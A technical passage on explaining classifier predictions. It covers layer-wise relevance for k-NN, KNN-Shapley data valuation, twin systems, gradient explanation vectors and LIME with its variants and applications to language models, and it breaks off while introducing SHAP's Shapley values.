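In *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures*, Bley, Kauffmann and colleagues (2025) give each feature a score. They rewrite k-NN as a three-layer neural network and then apply layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a network's output back through its layers to the inputs.

The first layer has one unit for every pair of stored cases from opposite classes. For an "over" case uᵢ and an "under" case uⱼ, the unit computes

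zᵢⱼ = 2(uᵢ − uⱼ) · (x − mᵢⱼ)

where x is the new case and mᵢⱼ is the midpoint between the two stored cases. This equals the squared distance from x to uⱼ minus the squared distance from x to uᵢ, so it is positive when the "over" case is nearer. Write k as 2q − 1, so that q votes make a majority. For each "under" case, the second layer takes the q-th largest value across the "over" cases. The third layer takes the q-th smallest of the results. The output is the squared distance to the q-th nearest "under" case minus the squared distance to the q-th nearest "over" case. If it is positive, the "over" cases reach a majority first.

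For Frank, k = 3 and q = 2. The second-nearest "under" person is Ben, at a squared distance of 16, and the second-nearest "over" person is Dora, at 2. The output is 14, so the class is "over", as before. In the simplest version of the method, this output splits by feature:

- Units: (7 − 3)² − (7 − 6)² = 15
- Weight: (7 − 7)² − (7 − 8)² = −1

Frank's drinking accounts for the prediction, and his weight counts slightly against it. The settings that Bley and colleagues recommend would give different scores, because they spread the relevance over several neighbours and measure it from a different reference point. The whole calculation takes about as much computation as running the classifier twice.

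To test the scores, they removed features from most to least important, filled the gaps with plausible values and recorded whether the class changed. Each step counts as 1 if the class stays the same and −1 if it flips, and the result is the average over all steps. A lower average is better, because removing features that matter should flip the class early. They compared the scores with those from SHAP and from Occlusion, which replaces one feature at a time with its mean, on 300 test cases from each of 11 data sets. The table shows six of these data sets.

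| Data set | k | Occlusion | SHAP | Layered k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays (pneumonia) | 7 | 0.880 | 0.850 | 0.189 |
| Breast ultrasound images | 9 | 0.718 | 0.728 | 0.267 |
| Diabetes risk | 3 | 0.517 | 0.413 | 0.278 |
| Raisin varieties | 19 | 0.705 | 0.632 | 0.623 |
| Rice varieties | 25 | 0.727 | 0.661 | 0.683 |
| Car evaluation | 5 | 0.222 | 0.067 | 0.111 |

The layered method had the best score on nine of the 11 data sets, and SHAP had the best on the other two, rice and cars. The gap was very large for images and small for some of the tables of measurements. Bley and colleagues suggest that changing one feature rarely changes a vote, so Occlusion often measures no change. SHAP changes several features together, which helps, but this test used only ten random orders of removal, and more might have narrowed the gap.

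The rewritten model gives the same class as k-NN for every input but follows different steps. Its output for Frank depends on Ben, who is not one of Frank's three nearest neighbours. The feature scores therefore accurately show where the boundary lies relative to Frank, but the reader still needs the list of neighbours to see what the original program did.

### Credit for the stored cases

KNN-Shapley divides credit among the stored cases rather than the features. Jia, Dao and colleagues developed it in *Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2019) to split payments among people who contribute data, such as patients who upload their medical records. The method scores a set of stored cases by the share of the k votes that go to the correct class of a test case. It then gives each stored case its Shapley value, which is the average change in this score from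 adding that case when the cases are added one at a time in random order.

For most models, computing exact Shapley values means retraining on every possible subset of the data, and the number of subsets doubles with each extra case. For k-NN, sorting the cases by distance is enough. Number them from 1 (nearest) to N (farthest), and let cᵢ be 1 if case i has the correct class and 0 otherwise. If N is at least k, the farthest case has the value c_N / N, and the others follow from it one by one:

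sᵢ = sᵢ₊₁ + (cᵢ − cᵢ₊₁)/k × min(k, i)/i

Two cases next to each other in the ranking therefore have equal values if they have the same class. If their classes differ, swapping one for the other matters only when fewer than k nearer cases are present. The last factor is the weight of those situations in the average.

With k = 3, if a breath test shows that Frank is over the limit, Eve and Dora each receive 1/3 and the other three people receive nothing. If the test shows that he is under the limit, the model was wrong, and Eve and Dora each receive −0.13 while Ann, Ben and Carl each receive 0.2. Ann and Ben get credit although they did not vote, because they would have voted in a smaller data set. These values therefore measure how much each case helps to classify Frank correctly, not which cases produced his prediction.

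Jia and colleagues ran the method on up to 10 million cases, and it was up to a thousand times faster than the usual approximation by random sampling. *A Note on "Efficient Task-Specific Data Valuation for Nearest Neighbor Algorithms"* (Wang and Jia, 2023) later replaced the score with one that better reflects how k-NN performs. The new score is as fast to compute as the original and was better at detecting mislabelled cases on most data sets.

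The fast calculation does not apply directly to k-NN models that give nearer neighbours more weight. For these models, the exact method of Jia and colleagues takes time proportional to N to the power k, which is impractical for large data sets. *Efficient Data Shapley for Weighted Nearest Neighbor Algorithms* (2024) shows that some changes to the model's setup make an efficient calculation possible.

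### Twin systems

A twin system uses a k-NN model to explain a neural network trained on the same data. The network makes the prediction, and the k-NN model retrieves similar training cases as an explanation. Ordinary distances would not work well, because they may depend on features the network ignores. The designer therefore extracts a measure of each feature's importance from the network and uses it in the search for neighbours.

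Kenny and Keane (2019), in *Twin-Systems to Explain Artificial Neural Networks using Case-Based Reasoning*, compared seven ways of using a k-NN model to explain a neural network. The most successful ones use a saliency method to estimate how much each feature contributed to the network's output, for every training case and for the new case. The k-NN model then compares these contributions instead of the raw feature values, so two cases count as similar if the same features contributed most to the network's output in both.

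They measured how often the k-NN model and the network predicted the same class. On seven tabular data sets, agreement averaged 0.911 with ordinary k-NN, 0.933 with weights from LIME and 0.990 with contributions from the saliency method DeepLIFT. In five tests on images, DeepLIFT raised average agreement from 0.849 to 0.996.

These figures probably overstate how often the k-NN model agrees with the network. Kenny and Keane first removed the training cases that the network misclassified, and agreement was lower when they kept them, although the ranking of the methods hardly changed. Also, for networks with one output per class, the contributions are calculated for the class that the network predicted, which indirectly gives the k-NN model information about the answer it is supposed to match. This may be one reason DeepLIFT reached perfect agreement on all three tabular data sets with more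 than two classes but not on the four with two.

In one of Kenny and Keane's examples, a network misclassifies a handwritten 6 as a 0. The twin retrieves three training images labelled 0 that look rather like a 6, which makes the mistake understandable. But unlike a k-NN classifier, the network did not use these images when it made its prediction. Kenny and Keane describe the approach as much closer to justification than to transparency.

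In *How Case-Based Reasoning Explains Neural Networks*, Keane and Kenny (2019) checked 1,102 search results and found 34 papers on true twin systems, the first from 1999. Fewer than five of the papers they examined adequately tested whether the cases help users understand a model. They add that the approach works only if the extracted weights match what the network does and if users know enough to see how the retrieved cases relate to the new one.

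The neighbours in a twin system illustrate the network's prediction and are good evidence of which training cases it treats alike, but they don't show whether the three zeros caused the mistake.

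## Explaining any classifier by the gradient of its class probability

A nomogram suits models that add up evidence, and a list of neighbours suits k-NN. In *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2010) proposed one kind of explanation for every classifier. They use the gradient of the class probability, a list of numbers that shows how the probability would change if each feature of a case changed slightly. A large positive number means the probability rises quickly as the feature increases, and a number near zero means it hardly changes.

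The paper, which circulated as a preprint in 2009, claims that only decision trees could explain individual decisions at the time. This is too strong, because a nomogram marked for one person had already explained an individual decision in 2004.

### The Bayes classifier and the explanation vector

The method starts from the Bayes classifier, which picks the class with the highest true probability given the features. No other classifier with the same features has a lower error rate. It differs from naive Bayes, which only estimates these probabilities and can get them wrong. For example, 46% of the adult women in third class on the Titanic survived. If this were the true probability, the Bayes classifier would predict that such a woman died and be wrong for 46% of them. Naive Bayes gives her a 65% chance of survival, so it predicts that she survived and is wrong for 54%.

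Write g* for the Bayes classifier and Y for the true class. The explanation vector for a case x₀ is the gradient of the probability that the case belongs to any class other than the predicted one:

ζ(x₀) = ∂/∂x P(Y ≠ g*(x₀) | X = x), taken at x = x₀

A positive entry means that increasing the feature makes the predicted class less likely. With two classes, Baehrens and colleagues use a simpler version, the gradient of p(x), where p(x) is the probability of the positive class. Nobody knows the true probabilities in practice, so they take p from the trained model.

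Suppose there is one feature, x, and two equally common classes. In each class x follows a normal distribution with variance 1, and the means are −1 and +1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the positive class are 2x, which gives

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−2x)) and p′(x) = 2 p(x) (1 − p(x))

| x | Probability of the positive class | Gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 0.98 | 0.035 |
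| 3 | 0.998 | 0.005 |

The gradient is largest at the decision boundary and shrinks as the classifier becomes more certain. At x = 2, the classifier gives a probability of 98% entirely because of x, yet the gradient is a fourteenth of its value at the boundary. The gradient measures how much a small change in x would alter the prediction, not how much x contributed to it.

The fading comes from the probability scale, because the log-odds have a slope of 2 everywhere. The fading makes comparisons between cases misleading, but the features of one case can still be compared, because the factor p(1 − p) multiplies every entry of the vector and leaves their order unchanged. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) later applied a similar technique to images, using a network's raw class scores instead of its probabilities.

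### A smooth imitation of k-NN

k-NN has no useful gradient. In the breath-test example, Frank has the same three nearest neighbours if he drinks 6.9 or 7.1 units instead of 7, so the output does not change. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere. At the border between two classes the output jumps, and there is no gradient at all.

Support vector machines (SVMs) have a different problem. They score a case by its similarity to selected training cases, and with the usual similarity measure the score flattens out far from the data. Baehrens and colleagues illustrate this with two classes that form clusters on a line. Cases beyond either cluster should belong even more clearly to the nearer class, but the score falls back towards zero there, so its gradient points the wrong way. Bley and colleagues found that the squared gradient of an SVM's score was a poor guide to which features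 mattered. In their feature-removal test, it did worst of six methods on nine of 11 data sets, although it did best on the rice varieties data set.

For such classifiers, Baehrens and colleagues build a smooth imitation called a Parzen window classifier and take the gradient of that. Every stored case votes, and its vote has the weight

exp(−d² / 2σ²)

where d is its distance from the new case and σ is the width of the window. The probability of a class is its share of the total weight. The stored cases carry the labels that the original classifier gives them, which may differ from their true classes. The width is chosen to make the imitation disagree with the original on as few cases as possible. This procedure uses only predicted classes, so it works for any classifier.

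For two classes, the gradient of the imitation simplifies to

∇p = p (1 − p) (m₁ − m₀) / σ²

where m₁ and m₀ are the weighted average positions of the stored cases in the positive and negative class. The vector thus points from the average "under" case near Frank towards the average "over" case. The table gives the results for two widths, with weight measured in tens of kilograms as before.

| Width σ | Probability of "over" | Gradient for alcohol, per unit | Gradient for weight, per 10 kg |
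|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.042 | −0.029 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.130 | −0.039 |

In both imitations, more alcohol counts towards "over" and more weight counts against it. Both also give the same classes as the k-NN model (k = 3) for Frank and all five stored people, so these six cases give no reason to prefer either width. But 10 kg of weight matters 70% as much as a unit of alcohol in the first imitation and only 30% as much in the second. The k-NN model has no gradient that could show which is right. The gradient therefore explains the imitation rather than k-NN itself, and the designer's choice of σ partly determines the explanation. The layered network of Bley and colleagues avoids part of this problem because it has exactly the same decision boundary as k-NN.

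### Irises, digits and molecules

Baehrens and colleagues tried the imitation on a k-NN model that classified iris flowers by the length and width of their petals and sepals. The model had to distinguish *Iris versicolor* from two other species, *setosa* and *virginica*, grouped as one class. They trained it on 100 of 150 flowers with k = 4 and tested it on the other 50, of which it misclassified four (8%). The best imitation, with a width of 0.26, had a 3% error in reproducing the model's classes.

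The explanation vectors showed that petal length and width together mattered most. They pointed in opposite directions for the two species in the second class, because *setosa* petals are smaller than *versicolor* petals and *virginica* petals are larger. A global ranking of features would show only that petals matter. Averaging the gradients over all the flowers could hide even that, because positive and negative values cancel out.

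This result is stronger evidence about the flowers than about the k-NN model. The model misclassified only three of its 100 training flowers, so a Parzen window classifier built from the true species instead of the model's labels would probably have given nearly the same vectors.

The second experiment used an SVM that distinguishes handwritten twos from eights in images of 16 × 16 pixels. The SVM was trained on 100 images and misclassified 5% of 100 test images. The imitation disagreed with it on 2%. The explanation vector has one entry per pixel, so it can be shown as an image that marks where to add ink and where to remove it.

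To check the vectors, Baehrens and colleagues moved each digit along its vector in equal steps. Some twos gained the missing strokes of an eight. One training image labelled "two" was actually a dash included by mistake, but its vector still showed sensible strokes to add. Many eights never turned into twos, probably because they lay deep among the other eights. The vectors were also less clear on the test images. The researchers did not recalculate the vector as the digit changed, so a failed transformation does not show that the vector was wrong at the starting point. They judged the resulting images by eye and did not report how often the edits changed the SVM's classification.

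The largest study predicted whether chemical compounds cause DNA mutations, an effect drug developers need to avoid. The data were laboratory results for 6,512 compounds, 2,000 of which were used for training. The features were counts of 142 molecular substructures in each compound. The classifier was a Gaussian process, which returns a probability whose gradient can be calculated from a formula, so this study did not need an imitation of the classifier.

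Chemists already knew that ten of the substructures promote mutations and five counteract them. Nine of the ten had mostly positive gradients, and all five protective ones had mostly negative gradients. When Baehrens and colleagues ranked all 142 substructures by average gradient, those nine came near the top, and the five protective ones had an average rank of 138. The exception, aromatic nitrosamine, ranked 81st. Very few compounds contained it, and too few of those were in the training data for the model to learn its effect.

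The averages did not show an exception for steroids, a family of molecules that includes many hormones. Epoxides, substructures that generally promote mutations, had positive gradients in almost all other compounds that contained them, but gradients just below zero in almost all steroids that did. Researchers had reported in 1983 that steroids are immune to this effect of epoxides, but the model was not given this finding. The gradients suggested a similar but less clear pattern for another substructure, aliphatic nitrosamine. Baehrens and colleagues had not seen that pattern discussed in the pharmaceutical literature.

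These gradients describe the model itself, so their agreement with chemistry is good evidence that the model learned real chemical patterns. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if a chemist changed a molecule, because a gradient describes a very small change and a chemist can't add a fraction of an epoxide group.

The same difficulty affects any feature that cannot vary continuously. The spam filter's formula is 0.1 + 0.2a + 0.3b + 0.3ab, where a stands for "free" and b for "winner". For a message with both words, the gradient for each word equals the effect of deleting that word, which is 0.5 for "free". Replacing a with a² leaves the output for every possible message unchanged, because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. But the gradient for "free" doubles to 1, because it depends on the formula's output at fractional values of a, which no message can have.

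### Where the gradient fails

Baehrens and colleagues discuss several limits of their method, including the case where a class lies between two groups of the other class. At the centre, the probability of the class peaks, so the gradient is zero. A *versicolor* flower with petals midway between those of the other two species could be in this position. Second derivatives can still identify the feature that matters, but they can't give it a positive or negative sign, because changing it in either direction leads towards the other class. If the probability is flat around the case, the second derivatives are zero too.

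A wider Parzen window can supply a gradient in flat regions, but it makes the approximation of the classifier less accurate. In one example, the width that best matched an SVM was 0.00069, which gave useful vectors at the class boundaries but zero vectors inside the classes. A width of 0.1 gave vectors that pointed towards the other class throughout, so every case had an explanation. At 1.0 the approximation was so smooth that some vectors pointed the wrong way. Baehrens and colleagues consider 0.1 more useful in practice than 0.00069, although it matches the SVM less closely.

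The imitation also receives only class labels, so two classifiers that agree on all the labels have exactly the same estimated explanations, even if one is a k-NN model and the other a neural network.

Gradients taken directly from a model have their own weaknesses. A single outlier in the training data can distort the gradient near it more than it distorts the prediction. To reduce this, Baehrens and colleagues suggest averaging the gradients in a small region around the case. Far from its training data, a Gaussian process returns a probability of 0.5, whatever the nearest class, so in a region where it predicts the negative class, the gradient can point away from all the data, including the positive cases. Baehrens and colleagues do not consider this serious, because such gradients are extremely small and would not make a feature look important.

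Imitating a classifier is also much harder when there are many features. *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), the paper that introduced LIME, tested the Parzen method on book and DVD reviews, with words as features. The classifiers were logistic regressions and decision trees that used at most ten words for any review, so the words an explanation should identify were known. The ten words with the largest Parzen gradients included only a small share of them, which the paper attributes to the large number of features. In a second test, a simulated user chose between two classifiers based on their explanations. With the Parzen method, it picked the better classifier only slightly more often than it would have by chance.

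## How LIME fits a simple model around one prediction

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, fits a new simple model, called the surrogate, for each prediction. The surrogate only needs to imitate the classifier accurately near the case being explained, whereas a Parzen window classifier has to imitate it across all possible inputs. As Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe in *Why Should I Trust You?*, LIME creates altered copies of the case, records the classifier's output for each copy and fits the surrogate to the results, and the surrogate's coefficients are the explanation.

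### The algorithm

LIME first divides the case into components that a person can recognise, such as words in a text or superpixels (patches of neighbouring pixels with similar colours) in an image. The classifier may use different features, such as word embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words), but the explanation refers only to these recognisable components. A list of ones and zeros, z′, records which components are present, so the original case is a list of ones.

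The program then makes altered copies of the input, typically thousands, by removing components at random, either deleting words or turning superpixels grey. For each copy z, it records f(z), the classifier's probability for the class the user wants to explain.

Copies that resemble the original case x count for more in the fit. The weight of a copy is

π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

where D is a distance, such as Euclidean distance for images. This formula is called the kernel, and σ is its width. An unaltered copy has a weight of 1, and the weight falls towards zero as the distance grows. With a small σ it falls quickly.

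The last step fits a linear model g(z′), which has a constant and one coefficient for each component. The fit minimises the weighted squared error:

L(f, g, π) = Σ π(z) [f(z) − g(z′)]²

The user sets a limit K on the number of components in the explanation. Finding the best K components would take too long, so LIME selects K components with Lasso, a form of regression that sets many coefficients to zero. It then refits the coefficients of the selected components by least squares.

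Ribeiro and colleagues state the objective more generally. The explanation is the model g that minimises

L(f, g, π) + Ω(g)

where Ω(g) measures how complex g is. For a decision tree, Ω could be the depth of the tree. In the linear version, Ω is zero for up to K components and infinite for more.

With 5,000 samples, explaining a prediction by a random forest of 1,000 decision trees took under three seconds on a laptop in 2016. Explaining a prediction by Google's Inception image network took about ten minutes. Inception gave one picture of an acoustic guitar a probability of 0.32 for "electric guitar" and 0.24 for "acoustic guitar". The superpixels that counted towards "electric guitar" included the fretboard, which makes the mistake understandable.

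The choice of components limits what an explanation can express. If a classifier labels sepia photographs "retro", no set of superpixels can explain the label, because the tint covers the whole picture. A linear surrogate also fits badly if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring the surrogate's error on the samples and showing it to the user.

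### A model with two features

Suppose a classifier has two features and the case to explain has both. There are four possible copies, and in this example LIME uses each once.

| First feature | Second feature | Classifier's output | Weight | Surrogate's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| present | present | 0.9 | 1 | 0.91 |
| present | absent | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.58 |
| absent | present | 0.5 | 1/2 | 0.48 |
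| absent | absent | 0.1 | 1/4 | 0.14 |

The weighted fit is

g(z′) = 0.14 + 0.43 z′₁ + 0.33 z′₂

The first feature adds 0.4 to the classifier's output if the second is present (0.9 − 0.5) and 0.5 if it is absent (0.6 − 0.1). The two copies used for the first difference have twice the weight of the two used for the second, so the first feature's coefficient is (2 × 0.4 + 0.5) / 3 = 0.43. The same calculation for the second feature gives (2 × 0.3 + 0.4) / 3 = 0.33.

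The surrogate returns 0.91 for the original case, not 0.9, because no linear model fits all four outputs. (Kernel SHAP fits a similar regression, but with weights that force an exact match.)

If D is the Euclidean distance between the lists of ones and zeros, these weights correspond to a kernel width of 1.20. Other widths give other explanations of the same prediction:

| Kernel width σ | Weight with one feature removed | Weight with both removed | First coefficient | Second coefficient |
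|---|---|---|---|---|
| very large | 1 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| 1.20 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.33 |
| 0.75 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Each of these rows measures a different effect, so none is the correct one. A narrow kernel gives the effect of removing one feature from this case, while a wide kernel averages that effect over all the combinations of features, including ones that have little in common with the case.

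The differences are small here because the effects of the two features are nearly additive. They are larger for the spam filter, where "free" adds 0.5 to the probability if "winner" is present and 0.2 if it is absent. For a message with both words, the coefficient for "free" is 0.50 with a very narrow kernel, 0.40 with a width of 1.20 and 0.35 with a very wide one. With two features, changing the width moves both coefficients by the same amount, so the more important feature stays the same. With three or more features, the ranking can change too.

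The sampling rule also affects the result. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024) write in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* that LIME picks the number of components to remove uniformly between one and the total. With two features, half of the copies would lack both, a quarter would lack only the first and a quarter only the second. Multiplying these shares by the weights of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/2 gives all three altered versions equal influence, while the original case has almost none. The coefficients become 0.50 and 0.40, and the surrogate returns 1.0 for the case being explained.

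### The newsgroup classifier

Ribeiro and colleagues trained an SVM to tell whether a post came from an internet discussion group about Christianity or one about atheism. It classified 94% of held-out posts correctly. But LIME's explanation of one prediction listed "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were from the atheism group. Removing the message headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

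To check how well the classifier would work elsewhere, they collected 819 web pages on each subject. The SVM classified only 57.3% of these pages correctly, where guessing would get 50%. They also trained a version without many of the words that did not generalise. It did worse on held-out posts (88.6%) but better on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by held-out accuracy alone would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages. The improvement is good evidence that the original SVM relied on words like those in LIME's explanation, and this evidence doesn't depend on LIME being right.

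One explanation covers only one post, so a user needs to see several. SP-LIME, an extension in the same paper, chooses which posts to show. It ranks a word as more important if it has large coefficients in many explanations. It then picks posts one at a time, each time taking the one whose explanation adds the most total importance from words not yet shown. This procedure always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

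### Simulated tests of faithfulness

Ribeiro and colleagues ran three tests without human subjects, using 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. The first used the logistic regressions and decision trees that the Parzen method had done badly on. LIME's lists of ten words contained, on average, over 90% of the words that these classifiers used. A simpler method that removes one word at a time did much worse on decision trees, because deleting a single word often doesn't change the prediction.

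This is a fairly easy test for LIME, because deleting a word these classifiers ignore never changes their output. Recall also measures only whether a word is on the list, not whether its coefficient is accurate.

In the second test, the researchers randomly labelled 25% of the features untrustworthy and counted a prediction as untrustworthy if removing those features changed it. A simulated user had to identify such predictions by removing the same features from LIME's surrogate and checking whether its output changed. LIME did better than the Parzen method, one-at-a-time removal and a random choice of words, for all four types of classifier and both sets of reviews. However, the test favours methods like LIME, because it defined the correct answers by removing words, which is also how LIME produces its explanations.

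The third test measured whether explanations could help a user choose the better of two classifiers. The researchers added ten artificial words, each of which appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. In the test data, each appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it did not help predict the class. The researchers trained pairs of random forests whose accuracy was almost equal on validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on test data. A simulated user distrusted any artificial word that appeared in an explanation, then chose the classifier with fewer predictions that depended on such words. Over 800 runs, LIME led the user to the better classifier more often than one-at-a-time removal did, and it did best when SP-LIME chose the reviews.

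### LIME for tables

For tables, LIME replaces numbers instead of deleting them. It divides each numerical feature into bins, four by default, that contain equal shares of the training data. For each sample, it independently picks a random bin for every feature and draws a number from that bin. The feature's entry in z′ is 1 if the number falls in the same bin as the original value and 0 otherwise. A coefficient for age then compares one range of ages, perhaps 28 to 38, with all other ages.

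Garreau and von Luxburg (2020), in *Explaining the Explainer*, worked out what this procedure returns when the model itself is linear, f(x) = a₁x₁ + … + a_d x_d + b. They assumed normally distributed data and set no limit on the number of features in the explanation. With enough samples, the coefficient of feature j approaches

βⱼ = −aⱼθⱼ / [αⱼ(1 − αⱼ)]

Here αⱼ is the weighted share of samples in the same bin as the case, and θⱼ depends on the bin's edges and the kernel width. The formula equals aⱼ times the difference between the feature's weighted average inside the bin and outside it.

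When the model being explained is linear, LIME gives a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, to any feature that model ignores. But the sizes of the coefficients can mislead. Garreau and von Luxburg tested LIME on the model f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂, in which these two features matter equally and eight others do not matter. At a kernel width of 1, the coefficients of x₁ and x₂ were about 11.4 and −4.1. At a width of 0.53, the second coefficient was zero, so the explanation left out a feature as important as the first.

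LIME can give a feature a coefficient of zero even when the model's output rises or falls steadily with that feature. This happens when the case is in a middle bin, with samples on both sides, and the higher and lower outputs outside the bin average out to the output inside it. According to the formula, an even narrower kernel would reverse the coefficient's sign. The surrogate also returns roughly the model's output at the weighted centre of the bin instead of at the case itself. It can therefore be wrong even when the model is a straight line.

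Garreau and von Luxburg measured distance between the actual feature values, but the standard software measures it between the lists of ones and zeros. They expect both versions to behave alike. But for a linear model, the standard distance gives every value within a bin the same weight, so the kernel width cancels out of the coefficients. The width then matters only when features interact, as in the two-feature example. Even with the standard distance, a feature can get a misleadingly small coefficient, because its average values inside and outside the bin may be close.

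### Instability between runs

Running LIME twice on the same prediction can give two different explanations, because each run draws new samples. Ribeiro and colleagues thought the weighting made the method fairly robust to this noise. *Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025), a survey of LIME and its variants, lists instability among LIME's five main problems. The others are samples that do not represent the area around the case, a poor match between surrogate and classifier, explanations that are hard to interpret, and slow computation.

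In the two-feature example, the noise arises because no linear model fits all four outputs, so a run that happens to draw more copies without either feature gives different coefficients. If the features' effects added up, every run with enough variety in its samples would give the same coefficients. The analysis by Garreau and von Luxburg implies that the noise shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving the noise takes four times as many samples. In their experiments on a house-price data set with 13 features, 1,000 samples were enough for the coefficients to cluster around the predicted values across 20 runs.

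Knab and colleagues cover dozens of variants of LIME, which address these problems in different ways:

| Variant | What it changes |
|---|---|
| DLIME | Groups the training data into clusters and samples from the case's neighbours |
| S-LIME | Estimates how many samples a stable explanation needs |
| BayLIME | Fits a Bayesian regression, which can include prior knowledge |
| OptiLIME | Chooses a kernel width that balances stability against accuracy |
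| GLIME | Draws its samples from a distribution concentrated near the case |
| ALIME, MeLIME | Generate samples that resemble the training data |
| QLIME | Fits a quadratic surrogate instead of a linear one |

A more stable explanation isn't necessarily more faithful. A method that always uses the same samples will repeat the same mistake if those samples are poorly chosen. Prior knowledge can also stabilise the coefficients by pulling them towards what the user already believed. A very narrow kernel leaves few samples with much weight, which increases the noise. For tabular data, it may leave only samples from the same bins as the case, so there is nothing to compare.

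It is hard to tell which variant works best. Knab and colleagues found no available code for about half of the variants, and many papers compare their method only with the original LIME.

### Unrealistic samples and correlated features

LIME removes or changes features independently, so it creates cases that could not occur. On the Titanic data, it would create children in the crew. The classifier's training data contpain no such cases, so its output for them may be arbitrary, but LIME still fits the surrogate to that output.

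Correlated features also affect what the classifier learns. Suppose two header words almost always occur together, and a classifier returns 0.9 for "atheism" if a post contains at least one of them and 0.1 if it contains neither. If a post contains both, deleting one doesn't change the prediction, so a very narrow kernel gives each word a coefficient of zero, even though the prediction depends entirely on the two words. A wider kernel gives a better explanation here, with each coefficient rising to 0.27 under the weights from the two-feature example and to 0.40 under a very wide kernel.

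In text, deleting words also breaks the grammar. Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, give the example of "The movie was bad" becoming "movie bad". They instead have a large language model fill each gap with other words and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Half of the fillings should preserve the predicted class, and half should change it. Their method needs only 20 samples per text. They avoid the free paraphrasing used in an earlier method, LLiMe, because changing several things at once makes it hard to tell which change affected the output.

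An evaluation of LIME-LLM compared explanations with the words people had marked as important in 50 texts from each of three tasks. The score is the probability that a marked word ranks above an unmarked one, so a random ranking scores 0.5. LIME-LLM raised the score from 0.51 to 0.68 for the sentiment of film reviews, from 0.34 to 0.63 for hateful or offensive posts, and from 0.26 to 0.60 for ungrammatical sentences.

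This is better evidence of plausibility than of faithfulness, because the classifier may not use the words that people consider important. The language model also influences the samples, since the method tends to mask words that already seem important, such as strong sentiment words. That could make the explanations match human opinion better without making them more faithful to the classifier. Noise alone would give a score of about 0.5, so LIME's two scores far below that suggest a systematic effect on the ranking, which unreliable outputs for broken sentences don't fully explain.

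### LIME for language models

Applying LIME to a language model requires two further choices. The first is how to turn the model's text output into a number that the regression can predict. The second is how to keep the computation manageable, since prompts can contain thousands of words and LIME may need to run the model thousands of times.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues turn the output into a number in several ways. If the model's probabilities are available, they use the average log-probability of the words in the original response, given the altered prompt. If the model returns only text, they measure how similar the new response is to the original. They first divide the input into large units such as sentences, then split the most important ones into phrases or words. Their version of LIME uses a fixed number of samples per unit, for example ten, and removes only a few units at a time.

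*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) identifies which sentences in a supplied document led a model to a statement. It removes random sets of sentences and fits a Lasso regression to the log-odds of the original response. One example used 32 altered versions of a 98-sentence context. Ordinary regression could not determine 98 coefficients from 32 results, but Lasso can work because usually only a few sentences matter.

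ContextCite has no kernel and keeps or removes each sentence with equal probability, so a typical sample lacks half of the document. The coefficients therefore describe the model's behaviour on heavily cut versions of the text. This makes little difference when the sentences' effects add up on the log-odds scale, as they roughly did in an example about the weather in Antarctica, where two sentences accounted for most of the response. It could matter a lot when two sentences contain the same fact and either one is enough to produce the response.

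More recent work uses units of various sizes. *LAMP* (2025) includes, for comparison, a version of LIME that makes 50 altered copies of each text, with a 10% to 30% chance of deleting each word. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) makes small edits to a prompt's tokens (words or parts of words) and measures closeness by Word Mover's Distance, which reflects how far apart two texts are in meaning. *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance* (2026) builds on LIME to estimate how components of a prompt affect the results.

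Running each altered prompt through a commercial model costs money, and the model may not return its probabilities. *RoPE-LIME* (2026) avoids both problems by running the altered prompts through a smaller open model. The large model generates the response once, and the small one calculates how probable that response is under each altered prompt. The coefficients therefore show how the changes affect the small model, and they explain the large model only to the extent that the changes affect both models similarly.

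Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, explain a language model's response without altering the prompt. They first train a surrogate on many of the model's prompts and responses, then use it to train a second network to mark which prompt sentences influenced a chosen sentence of the response. They use whole sentences because a single token is often ambiguous without its context. Explaining a response needs no further queries to the language model, but the explanation relies on patterns learned from other prompts. Unlike LIME, the method does not test how the model's response changes when a sentence is removed from the prompt being explained.

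## How SHAP divides a prediction among its features

LIME's coefficients change with the kernel width because the effect of one feature often depends on whether another is present. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) divides such joint effects among the features using the Shapley value, a fixed rule that Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide a group's gains among its members.

### The Shapley value

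In a cooperative game, every group S of players has a value v(S), such as the profit those players could make together. Suppose the players join one at a time and each receives the amount they add to the group's value. This amount depends on who has already joined, so a player's Shapley value is the average amount over all possible orders of joining.

For a classifier, the features are the players and the output is the value. In the two-feature example used for LIME, the output is 0.1 with neither feature, 0.6 with only the first, 0.5 with only the second and 0.9 with both.

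| Order of joining | Added by the first feature | Added by the second feature |
|---|---|---|
| First, then second | 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 | 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 |
| Second, then first | 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 | 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.35 |

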